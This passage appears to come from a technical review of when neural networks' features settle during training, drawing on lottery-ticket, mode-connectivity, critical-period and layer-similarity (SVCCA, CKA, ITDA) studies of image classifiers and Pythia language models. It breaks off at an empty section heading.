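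To test this idea, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (*Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, 2025) trained two full networks from different random weights. They paired the networks' neurons layer by layer so that the activations of each pair correlated as strongly as possible. Then they reordered the first network's IMP mask to fit the second network, which they trained with that mask from an early checkpoint.

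| Mask, with 10% of weights kept | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 (four times as wide), CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| In its original network | 91.2% | 75.4% |
| In the new network, reordered | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| In the new network, unchanged | 88.7% | 71.1% |

Reordering recovers about 28% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100, so part of a mask's value depends on which neuron computes which feature. The method works better in wider networks, where neurons are easier to pair, but a large gap remains on ImageNet. Adnan and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect pairing, because their algorithm searches only some of the possible orders. A gap would also remain if the two networks had divided their features among neurons differently, as in the rotation example with French text and quoted speech.

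We can infer little from this evidence about when features are fixed. The pairing relies on activations at the end of training, so it reflects what neurons do by then. When training started from step 0, neither the reordered mask nor the original ticket worked well.

The same study has better evidence that an early state and a mask together largely determine how the trained network behaves. Adnan and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 ticket five times and compared the predictions. On average, two of the resulting networks disagreed on 3.5% of test images, compared with 9.3% for independently pruned networks.

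The starting weights alone don't determine a winning ticket's outputs. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) compared different tickets, some from the same starting network and some from different ones. No two gave exactly the same outputs, and tickets from the same network were slightly less alike than tickets from different networks.

### Comparing tickets with full networks, neuron by neuron

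The most direct test of the inference from tickets to features is to train a ticket and check whether its neurons respond to the same things as the full network's. Frankle and Bau (2019) did this for three ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. They made the tickets with IMP, rewinding the weights to an early training step.

They labelled 2,048 units (channels) near the end of the network. For each unit, they marked the parts of images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with areas that people had labelled as, say, a texture or an object. If the overlap was more than 5% of the total area the two covered, they gave the unit that label.

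The number of labelled units hardly changed until accuracy began to fall. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that originally had a label still had one, and about 70% of those had the same label as before. So about 56% of the originally labelled units kept their concept after the network was pruned and retrained from an early checkpoint.

This is evidence that an early checkpoint influences which unit does what. But over 40% of the labelled units lost their label or got a different one, which is evidence against fixed features. At this level of pruning, the network was about one percentage point less accurate than the original, which may account for some of the changes.

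Two comparisons would make the 56% easier to interpret. The first is the agreement between units in the same position in independently trained networks, which is the level to expect by chance. The second is the agreement between two unpruned networks trained from the same early checkpoint. If that agreement were also close to 56%, the changes would come from ordinary randomness in training.

### A toy model with visible features

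In ordinary networks, researchers have to infer features from activations. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit chose a task for which they could read the features from the weights. The network receives a list of variables that are on or off and has to decide whether a formula is true. The formula consists of clauses that each name four variables. A clause is true when all four are on, and the formula is true when at least one clause is true.

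The network has one hidden layer, usually with 16 or 32 neurons. Before it comes a square matrix C₀ that mixes the inputs, as earlier layers in a deeper network would. If W₁ holds the hidden layer's weights, then

C₁ = W₁C₀

gives the total effect of each input variable on each hidden neuron. Each combination of a neuron and a clause has four entries in C₁, and the signs of these entries form a code.

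Neurons that push the output towards "true" tend to develop four positive entries, a code called 4P. This works as a logical AND because a neuron that adds up four inputs and subtracts 3 is positive only if all four are on. Neurons that push the output towards "false" tend to develop one positive and three negative entries, a code called 3N1P. They can respond when one variable of the clause is on and the others are off, which is evidence that the clause is false.

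The distance to a code is the number of entries that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero. The entries (0.9, 0.4, −0.2, 0.7) are at distance 1 from 4P because only the third has the wrong sign. Five of the 16 possible combinations of four signs are within distance 1 of 4P, so near-codes can easily arise by chance in an untrained network.

In one run, Bebchuk and Shavit kept the 25% of W₁ that was largest after training:

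| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network after training | 0.978 |
| Trained weights with the mask applied | 0.725 |
| Starting weights with the mask applied, before retraining | 0.856 |
| The same subnetwork after retraining | 0.963 |

The mask damaged the trained network, but it produced many codes in the untrained one. This happened because each entry of C₁ is a sum over many weights. If two weights contribute 0.3 and −0.5 to an entry that should be positive, their total of −0.2 has the wrong sign. Deleting the second weight leaves 0.3, which fits the code. Zhou and colleagues and Khan and colleagues saw the same effect in image classifiers, but the arithmetic is easier to see here.

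A larger experiment measured how much of the final code was present at the start. It used networks with 32 hidden neurons, kept half of W₁, and averaged over five random seeds and three kinds of mixing matrix. Each place in the table pairs one neuron with one clause.

| Starting state | Within distance 1, all places | Within distance 1, places that end up with a code | Full network's codes recovered on the same neuron |
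|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, step 0 | 39% | 59% | – |
| Random mask, step 0 | 37% | 55% | 20% |
| Ticket, step 0 | 37% | 69% | 53% |
| Ticket, epoch 10 | 39% | 79% | 54% |

Winning tickets do contain precursors of later codes. A ticket has no more near-codes overall than a random mask, but its near-codes are more often in the places where codes later form. Masking accounts for some of this. In the places where the full network ends up with codes, 59% of the patterns were close to being codes before masking and 67% were afterwards.

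Only about half of the full network's codes reappeared on the same neuron. Recovery was consistently higher when Bebchuk and Shavit counted codes that reappeared on any neuron, so retraining often rebuilds the same code on a different neuron. Starting from epoch 10 gave the ticket many more near-codes but barely increased how many returned to their original neuron.

Competition between codes helps explain the moves. In the single run, one neuron would have had four 4P codes if it had kept everything it had after rewinding, but retraining built one of them on another neuron. More generally, near-codes on crowded neurons were more likely to be lost. A mask also lost part of its advantage when the researchers drew new starting weights, so the mask alone doesn't fully describe the solution.

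Bebchuk and Shavit compare their result to curing cancer in mice, and describe the work as a research programme for larger networks rather than a general theory of tickets. Their scaling tests go up to 256 hidden neurons, still on the same type of formula. They expect that masks will also create new starting features in larger networks and that training will sharpen some of them, but the particular codes may not carry over. Language models have no list of correct features to measure distances from, so researchers would have to use learned features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, which introduce their own errors.

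### What a paper can cite tickets for

The ticket experiments support the claim that a few hundred steps of training can prepare a small part of an image classifier to learn the whole task by itself. They also give some reason to expect that early precursors influence which features form. They don't support the claim that a label given to a neuron at epoch 3 will still be correct at the end of training. The best available figures, 56% in ResNet-50 and 53–54% in the toy model, suggest that such a label would often be wrong. However, both figures compare a full network with a pruned and retrained one, not two checkpoints of a single run.

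Even without pruning, a researcher could test whether early training fixes features by making two copies of a network at an early checkpoint, training both to the end on differently ordered data, and matching their features. If the features were already fixed at the checkpoint, they should match almost as well across the copies as across two measurements of the same network.

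## How early is the outcome of training settled?

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues used a method they call instability analysis to find when the outcome of training stops depending on the random order of the data. They made two copies of image classifiers at an early checkpoint and trained both to the end on differently ordered data. They then compared the copies' error rates instead of their features.

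### Two copies and the line between them

The method has four steps:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end. Each copy sees the images in its own random order, with its own random alterations.
3. Mix the two sets of final weights in 30 different proportions and measure the error of each mixture.
4. Subtract the mean error of the two copies from the highest error found.

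If the copies end with weights W₁ and W₂, and E is the error rate, the result is

barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)], for α between 0 and 1.

Suppose the copies misclassify 8% and 9% of the test images, and the worst mixture misclassifies 35%. The copies' mean error is 8.5%, so the barrier is 26.5 points. If the barrier is below 2 points, a margin that allows for noise, the two copies are linearly mode connected, and Frankle and colleagues call the network stable at step k.

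The test is not very informative unless the line is straight, because researchers have found curved low-error paths even between image classifiers that started from different random weights. Straight low-error paths are rarer. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they typically require either shared early training or reordering one network's neurons to match the other's.

### When the barrier disappears

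At step 0, only LeNet, the small digit classifier, was stable. In all the other networks, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. The starting weights alone therefore don't settle the outcome. Stability came later, at the points in this table:

| Network | Full network stable from | Share of training | Pruned (IMP) subnetwork stable from |
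|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | step 0 | 0% | step 0 |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | 3% | step 500 |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 | 20% | epoch 5 |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 | 16% | epoch 6 |

"The first few epochs" fits the two CIFAR-10 networks, where step 2,000 is about epoch 5 and step 1,000 is about halfway through epoch 3, but it doesn't fit the ImageNet networks. The dates in the table are also based on test error. When stability was measured on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any step that Frankle and colleagues tried.

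Copies made later in training have fewer steps left in which to move apart, which could by itself explain their stability. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but gave both copies a full-length training run from step k and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the stability comes from the state of the network at step k, not from a shortage of time.

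A stable network still has a lot to learn: ResNet-20 gains roughly another 12 points of accuracy after step 2,000.

### Stability and lottery tickets

Stability also helps explain why some pruned networks train well and others don't. Frankle and colleagues ran the same analysis on IMP subnetworks. With the weights reset to step 0, subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy if and only if they were stable. When the weights were rewound to later steps instead, the failing subnetworks became stable at almost the same rewinding step at which they began to match the full network, which is probably why rewinding works.

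Stability alone isn't enough for a subnetwork to match the full network's accuracy, though. Randomly pruned LeNet subnetworks were close to stable but still less accurate than the full network. Subnetworks became stable and matched the full network's accuracy at about the same step only when they were heavily pruned, with 51.2% to 13.4% of the weights remaining in ResNet-20 and 6.9% to 1.5% in VGG-16.

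### How small a change is enough?

In instability analysis, the two copies see different data for the rest of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a single small change. They gave both copies the same data in the same order and made the computations deterministic, so that two unaltered copies ended up identical. Then they changed one copy's weights once and let training continue.

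For a ResNet-20 at initialization, a change 0.01% as large as the initial weights was enough to produce a large barrier at the end of training. Changing one weight by a tiny amount had the same effect. A change this small is less than the random variation that ordinary computing hardware introduces, so two runs with the same starting weights and the same data order can still end up in different regions.

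The sensitivity fell quickly, and the same changes caused much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way into training. By the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights caused any barrier. So stability keeps increasing well past the dates in the table, which mark only when a network can withstand a new data order. A longer learning-rate warmup and a wider, shallower network both reduced the sensitivity at initialization, but even together they didn't remove it.

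Kwok and colleagues tested whether the diverging copies had learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. They reordered one copy's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, but the barriers did not shrink. A better matching algorithm might shrink them, but they think it more likely that the copies compute different functions. Activations near the end of the network also differed more when the change was earlier or larger, according to a similarity measure that ignores rotations.

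Networks that have already been trained are much more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-10. Changing the weights at the start of fine-tuning caused no measurable barrier, even when the change was 1% as large as the initial weights. The copies stayed in the same low-error region, but even the smallest change led to clearly different weights. The distance between the copies was 39.4 after a change of 0.001% and 40.4 after a change of 1%.

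### Barriers without a rise in loss

Two networks can be separated in practice even when the loss is flat along the line between their weights. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain this through curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from a point.

A ball resting on the level floor of a valley stays where it is, even if the valley is wide at one end and narrow at the other. If something keeps shaking the ball, it tends to drift towards the wide end, because the steep walls of the narrow part keep pushing it back. Stochastic gradient descent shakes a network's weights in a similar way, since each batch of examples pulls them in a slightly different direction.

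In the simplest model of Di Carlo and colleagues, the loss is V(x, y) = ½g(y)x², where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, and g(y) is how steep the walls are at y. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, at x = 0. If x fluctuates much faster than y, the noise has the same average effect as adding a term proportional to T ln g(y) to the loss, where T is the noise strength. This term grows as the valley narrows and vanishes without noise. They call the resulting force entropic.

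They then repeated the copying experiment with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. When they copied the network later in training, the loss barrier on the line between the copies shrank quickly, but a bump in curvature on that line took longer to shrink. In another experiment, they placed a network on a curved low-loss path between two independently trained solutions and restricted its training to that path. The network moved back towards the nearer end, even where this meant a slightly higher loss. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which both add noise, sped this up.

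Di Carlo and colleagues stress that crossing such a barrier is extremely unlikely but possible. If they are right, a network enters a broad low-error region early and settles into a smaller part of it later. The 2-point criterion measures only when the network enters the broad region.

### What is known about language models

All the timings so far come from image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues also tested language models, but only during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned MultiBERT on several language tasks, starting from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. More pretraining did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable. On two tasks that involve judging whether one text follows from or answers another, the final checkpoint had the largest barriers of the three. Fine-tuning OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on maths problems could also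 become less stable with longer pretraining. Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may fit a model too closely to its original data and leave it brittle.

Related evidence about pretraining itself comes from models that differ from the first step. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using five models trained with different random seeds at each size. At each checkpoint, they measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

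| Training steps | Predictions across seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | about equally similar throughout | almost nothing; all tokens remain about equally likely |
| 16–256 | quickly become more alike | how common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | quickly become less alike | to use the preceding text |
| after 2,000 | slowly become more alike again | to use longer contexts |

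The models improved steadily throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 they were improving in different ways. Larger models became similar again faster afterwards. The smallest ones never fully did, and finished about as different from one another as they had started. On rare tokens, the models were even less alike at the end than at initialization. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected the pattern.

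The period of divergence covers roughly 0.2% to 1.4% of Pythia's 143,000 steps and includes step 1,000, by which time Stecher and colleagues found that most of the lasting features were already in place. The two findings are compatible because the lasting features that form early could differ from model to model, or models could share many features but use them differently in their predictions.

Other evidence suggests that the model as a whole settles later. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarizes earlier research on the same family of models, which found that representations change quickly up to about step 10,000 and stabilize somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 7% to 70% of the way through the run. The paper also found that models trained on differently ordered data went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each.

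Researchers have also looked for straight low-loss paths between finished language models. This is harder than for simple image classifiers because, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains, reordering neurons is only one of the ways to rearrange a transformer without changing its behaviour. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) used this wider set of rearrangements to align independently trained GPT-2 models with 30 to 50 million weights. It still found a loss barrier on the straight path, though allowing one bend greatly reduced the barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) develops a more flexible alignment method for much larger models.

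These studies compare models that shared no training. No study copies a language model partway through pretraining and trains both copies to the end, so they don't give a figure for language models comparable to the 3% for ResNet-20 or the 20% for ResNet-50.

### What a shared low-error region says about features

Mixing the weights of two networks averages neuron 5 of one with neuron 5 of the other. If the two neurons compute unrelated functions, the averaged neuron will usually compute neither well. A low barrier without reordering the neurons therefore suggests that neurons in the same position compute similar functions.

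The example with French text and quoted speech shows why. Let a₁ be high on French and a₂ high on quotations, and suppose the network should output a₁ − a₂. Network A has neurons (a₁, a₂) and output weights (1, −1). Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, (a₂, a₁), and output weights (−1, 1). Both give the right answer. But if we average their weights, both neurons compute (a₁ + a₂)/2 and both output weights are zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

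Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, tested this idea inside real image classifiers. (This is a different group from the one behind *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*.) They trained networks for a few epochs, made two copies, and trained these separately to the end. Then they compared two things in each layer: the activations of the network with mixed weights, and the same mixture of the two copies' activations. In almost every layer, these pointed in nearly the same direction. They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity. In symbols, if f(W) stands for a layer's activations in a network with weights W,

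f(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) ∝ αf(W₁) + (1 − α)f(W₂).

Independently trained networks had this property only after Zhou and colleagues reordered the neurons to match. The property is much stronger than a low barrier because it concerns the activations in every layer instead of a single error rate.

Part of their explanation is that later layers treat the two copies' activations in compatible ways. If H₁ and H₂ are the copies' activations in one layer, and U₁ and U₂ are the weights that the next layer applies to them, then approximately

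(U₁ − U₂)(H₁ − H₂) = 0.

Wherever the copies' activations differ, both sets of weights respond to the difference in the same way. Zhou and colleagues could connect the early layers of one copy directly to the later layers of the other, without training anything in between. This suggests that a probe from one copy might also work on the other, although they didn't test probes.

However, when Zhou and colleagues compared the copies' activations directly, they found clear differences. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with no barrier between them still had somewhat different representations.

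A variation on the two-neuron example shows that a low barrier can rule out a swap without ruling out a rotation large enough to make a neuron's label unreliable. Network B now has the neurons (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2, with output weights 0 and −√2, so its output is again a₁ − a₂. As in the earlier rotation, half of each neuron's variance comes from the other concept. Yet the network halfway between A and B outputs 0.85(a₁ − a₂), which is only slightly smaller than the correct output, and a classifier that uses only the sign would make no additional errors. In a real network, the nonlinear step at each neuron would make the halfway network less accurate.

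When networks are very wide, a low barrier between two of them doesn't rule out that their neurons have swapped places. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged the weights of independently trained image classifiers without first matching their neurons. At an equal average, a ResNet-20 made 32 times wider lost only 2.7 points of accuracy, and a VGG-11 made 16 times wider lost 1.3. Accuracy stayed high even after they shuffled the neurons at random. Wide networks seem to have enough spare capacity for the averaged network to hold both solutions with little interference, so it behaves like a vote between the two originals.

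This is less of a worry for networks of ordinary width. Frankle and colleagues found that error on the path between copies made at step 0 rose to the level of random guessing, while copies made later had no barrier, so the test distinguishes the two situations. But Ito and colleagues show that a low barrier does not prove that the neurons match, so claiming a match requires comparing the neurons themselves.

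Even if two copies end up alike, a feature they share may not have existed when the copies were made. Both might develop it long after they separate because their shared starting point and the data lead them to it. Both could likewise lose an early feature. Instability analysis compares two finished networks, not an early checkpoint with a later one from the same run, so it can't show whether a neuron labelled at step 2,000 will deserve the same label at the end. Even when error stays flat along the line between the two networks, the weights can still drift within the low-error region.

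### Lasting damage from early training

Another way to test how much early training matters is to disrupt it and see whether the network recovers. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, took this idea from biology. A cataract left untreated in a child can permanently impair vision in the affected eye, even if surgeons later remove it.

Achille and colleagues imitated a cataract by shrinking CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again, which destroys fine detail. They trained a convolutional network on these blurred images first and then on normal ones for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than one that had seen only normal images, with up to three times the error. When they blurred the images for just 40 epochs, the damage was greatest if the blur started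 around epoch 30, and a blur that started much later had little or no effect.

The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, so it can't be due only to a falling rate, which makes a network change more slowly and gives it less chance to recover.

Other kinds of spoiled data did less harm than blur. Networks that first trained on upside-down images or swapped class labels recovered quickly once the data returned to normal. Pure noise in place of images did cause lasting damage. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur was worse because the network wrongly learns from it that images contain no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about images from noise.

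A network trained on upside-down trucks presumably develops some features for them, and its recovery suggests that it can replace or adapt those features. A network that has only seen noise has no useful image features to preserve, yet its early training still lowers its final accuracy. Lasting damage can therefore come from a reduced ability to learn, without any early feature surviving.

Achille and colleagues also estimated how much the networks relied on each layer. They used Fisher information, which measures how much the output probabilities change when the weights change slightly, and summed it over all the weights in each layer. In normal training, the networks relied most on the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blurred images, they relied more on the upper layers, and this persisted after the images became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, this shift partly reversed.

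This is evidence of a lasting internal change, but only at the level of whole layers. A layer's total can stay the same while its individual weights and neurons change completely. It is therefore easy to read too much into the abstract's statement that strong early connections "do not appear to change during additional training".

A follow-up study, *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), tested how much the outcome can still change during training by varying the timing of weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero to help a network perform well on new data. With weight decay throughout 200 epochs, a network had a test error of about 5%. Starting it at epoch 50 raised the error to about 7%, even though it then stayed on for the remaining 150 epochs. Stopping it after about epoch 100 did no harm.

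The weights kept changing after the sensitive period. When Golatkar and colleagues switched off weight decay at epoch 75 or later, the network ended with noticeably different weights but the same accuracy, and the final weights all lay in a similar area. Switching it off at epoch 25 or 50 sent the weights to different areas. This fits the copying experiments, in which early training determines the region and later training moves the network within it.

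The length of the sensitive period depends on what the experimenter changes. For weight decay, Golatkar and colleagues found that it lasted 50 to 100 epochs, or a quarter to half of the run. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images improved performance on new data about equally whenever they did it. These results can't support a general claim about the first few epochs.

Early blur may not always be harmful. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) points out that human infants start with blurry vision, which may help the brain learn to recognize whole objects instead of relying on small details. Achille and colleagues measured accuracy on sharp images, where failing to pick up detail is a clear disadvantage.

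*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) is the extension that comes closest to showing a fixed representation. It describes a network that receives the left and right parts of each image through separate pathways and combines them later. Blurring the right input early in training permanently reduced how much the network used it, so the blur had a lasting effect on what the network represents as well as its accuracy. But this result concerns the balance between two whole pathways. The neurons that favoured the left input at the start could still have exchanged roles with one another many times before training ended.

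## Do layers settle in order, from the input upwards?

The copying experiments compare finished networks. Comparing each layer at earlier checkpoints with the same layer at the end of the run shows more directly when structure settles. Raghu and colleagues did this using SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). Nandan and colleagues cite their paper, among others, for the claim that patterns form in the first few epochs.

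### How SVCCA compares two layers

SVCCA starts from each neuron's list of activations over the same inputs and takes three steps:

1. **Find the main directions.** A singular value decomposition replaces the neurons with weighted sums of neurons that are uncorrelated with one another, and ranks these by how much of the layer's variance they explain. SVCCA keeps the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance and drops the rest.
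2. **Pair them up.** Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first layer's directions and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and so on.
3. **Average the correlations.** If the layers keep p₁ and p₂ directions, and ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair, the score is

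ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) / min(p₁, p₂).

A score of 1 means that every direction in one layer is a weighted sum of directions in the other. If the layers differ in size, this applies to the directions in the smaller one.

The first step is needed because CCA gives every direction equal weight, including those that are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues give the example of comparing a layer of 50 directions with two larger layers of 200, both of which contain those 50. The remaining 150 directions are noise in one larger layer and useful in the other, but CCA alone gives the same correlations for both. Dropping the low-variance directions first distinguishes the two cases. Real layers do seem to have many directions they don't need. In a CIFAR-10 network, 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a layer.

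### Lower layers first, with an exception

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared every layer throughout training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input came to resemble their final form sooner than layers further up. An LSTM, an older type of language model, showed a similar order.

According to the paper's abstract, networks converge "from the bottom up", but the description of the results makes an exception for "the very top layers". Perhaps these settle sooner because the training labels directly determine what they should produce.

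Some of the similarity between layers also comes from the networks' design. A normalization layer mostly rescales the output of the layer before it, so the two get almost the same score. Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow, make some parts of the residual network resemble earlier ones. Neighbouring layers that settle together are therefore not independent evidence.

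The paper doesn't support the claim about the first few epochs. It plots similarity against training steps and doesn't give the number of epochs the network takes to settle. If layers converge one after another, most of the network is still changing when the lowest layers settle. The finding is also about whole layers, not individual neurons.

### What happens when lower layers stop training

Raghu and colleagues also tested the order with what they call freeze training, in which each layer of the convolutional network stops updating at a point that depends on its position. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would freeze 10% of the way through the run, the fifth halfway through and the ninth at 90%. They froze the residual network block by block in the same way. Averaged over ten runs, the frozen networks needed less computation and performed better on new images than networks trained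 normally.

So the later updates to the lower layers were not needed for good accuracy. Those layers might still have changed if they had kept training. Accuracy could have stayed good because the upper layers were still learning and could adapt to the frozen layers' outputs. The experiment also doesn't show that a researcher could freeze the whole network early, because half of the layers were still training at the halfway point. Freezing layers from the top down on the same schedule would be a useful control. If that worked equally well, the benefit would not depend on the order in which layers settle.

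### Centered kernel alignment

Most later studies use a different measure, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It is called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the other layer. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

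CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when neurons in one layer covary with neurons in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA can also be read as a comparison of inputs: it is high when the two layers agree on which inputs are similar to each other.

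Both measures ignore some kinds of change:

| Change to a layer's neurons | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering them | ignores it | ignores it |
| Rotating the activations | ignores it | ignores it |
| Rescaling all neurons equally | ignores it | ignores it |
| Rescaling some more than others | ignores it if step 1 keeps the same subspace | score changes |
| Other reversible linear mixing | ignores it if step 1 keeps the same subspace | score changes |

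CCA by itself is unaffected by any reversible linear mixing of the neurons. The SVCCA column has a condition because SVCCA compares only the directions that together make up 99% of the variance. Kornblith and colleagues and *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) both point out that stretching some directions can change which ones are kept, and SVCCA then compares different subspaces.

Neither measure can show that a neuron kept its role, because both scores stay at 1 after the rotation that mixed French text with quoted speech in the two-neuron example.

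The measures differ in how they treat the size of activations. If the French neuron's activations triple while the quotation neuron's stay the same, SVCCA still gives 1, but CKA falls to 10/√(2 × 82), or 0.78. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA resembles CCA but gives more weight to directions with more variance.

Because of this weighting, a layer can have a nearly perfect CKA score even though most of its directions are new. For example, a layer might have one direction of variance 100 and ten directions of variance 1. At a later checkpoint, the large direction is the same, but ten unrelated directions have replaced the small ones. The mean CCA correlation is 1/11, or 0.09, while CKA is 100²/(100² + 10), or 0.999.

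The weighting helps for other purposes. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random weights and used each measure to find the matching layer in another copy. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, and SVCCA at most 15.1%. On transformers the gap was much smaller, and all the measures did reasonably well.

They also prove that any measure that ignores all reversible linear mixing of neurons generally gives every layer the same score when the layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. A CCA comparison is therefore informative only when there are considerably more inputs than neurons.

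### When do the layers of a language model settle?

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They used CKA to compare the outputs of each layer's attention heads and neurons during training with their outputs at the last checkpoint. In all five models, layers near the input approached their final state first.

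Larger models also settled sooner. At 20% of training, the average score in the largest model was 0.8 for the neurons' output and 0.7 for the attention heads' output. In the two smallest models the average was about 0.5, and their upper layers reached their final state only towards the end of training.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that nearly all layers in larger models stabilize within the first 20% of training. That is a generous reading of CKA scores of 0.7 and 0.8, since layers can change a lot and still have a high score. The 20% point is also not very early. In a Pythia run it falls at about 28,600 steps, or 60 billion tokens, far later than the 1,000 steps after which Stecher and colleagues found most of their lasting features.

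*Layer by Layer* found that Pythia's earliest layers soon stopped changing and that the middle layers of Pythia-410M, not the top ones, changed most. In those middle layers, a text's token activations became less spread out as training went on, and their path from one token to the next became smoother.

These results don't contradict the bottom-up order, because they describe how much each layer changed, not when it reached its final form. They also come from measures of a layer's overall shape. The measure of spread, prompt entropy, depends on how variance is divided among directions but not on which directions they are. A layer's representations could rotate without changing its entropy, so a stable score in the early layers is weak evidence that their contents stayed the same.

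The latest date comes from Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), who introduced *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. This method goes through a sample of text and approximates each activation using a few stored ones. If the approximation is too inaccurate, it stores the new activation, labelled with the text and token that produced it. The similarity of two checkpoints is the number of labels their stores share, divided by the number of labels that appear in either.

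Leask and colleagues did this every 10,000 steps for the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the first two layers converged, and only in the last third of training. Above those layers, the similarity just before the end of the run was lower in each successive layer.

The studies that compare layers with their final state agree on the order but disagree widely on the timing. Model size explains some of the disagreement, because Leask and colleagues tested only small models, which Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found to settle slowly. The measures matter too, because a small change in activations might swap one stored example for a similar one, which would lower the ITDA score even though the layer had barely changed. But ITDA is not just a noisier measure, since it was right 88% of the time when Leask and colleagues repeated the layer-matching test on copies of GPT-2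 Small, compared with 69% for CKA and 50% for SVCCA.

Comparing every checkpoint with the final one also makes layers appear to converge whether or not they do, because the final checkpoint matches itself perfectly. Similarity would climb to 1 even for a layer that changed at a steady rate throughout training. A curve that stays close to 1 over several checkpoints before the end is better evidence of settling, and the ITDA curves for the first two layers show this pattern.

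Even a language model's embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers before the first layer, can keep changing. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that many linguistic properties of Pythia's embeddings were strongest very early, but the embeddings kept moving long afterwards. Between steps 20,000 and 142,000, the words that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. A model sees few examples of such words, which may be why their embeddings take longer to settle.

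### Large directions early, small ones late

Part of the disagreement may come from assuming that a layer settles all at once. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* tracked the principal components of a ResNet-50 (the directions that explain the most variance in the finished network) as it trained on ImageNet. The largest components were almost fully developed after one epoch. Smaller ones developed gradually, and some didn't stabilize until the last epochs. Individual neurons showed no comparable order.

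If this holds more widely, a layer will appear to settle earlier under a measure that favours high-variance directions, such as CKA, than under one that also counts low-variance directions.

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found a similar split in Pythia, which it compared with Mamba, a language model of a different design. The two were already highly similar after 5,000 of Pythia's training steps, about 4% of the run, as measured by CKA and by which texts were nearest neighbours. But some properties of the whole space, such as the share of variance in its largest direction, stabilized only about 25% of the way through. An estimate of the number of dimensions in use rose and then fell.

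### What should a similarity score be compared with?

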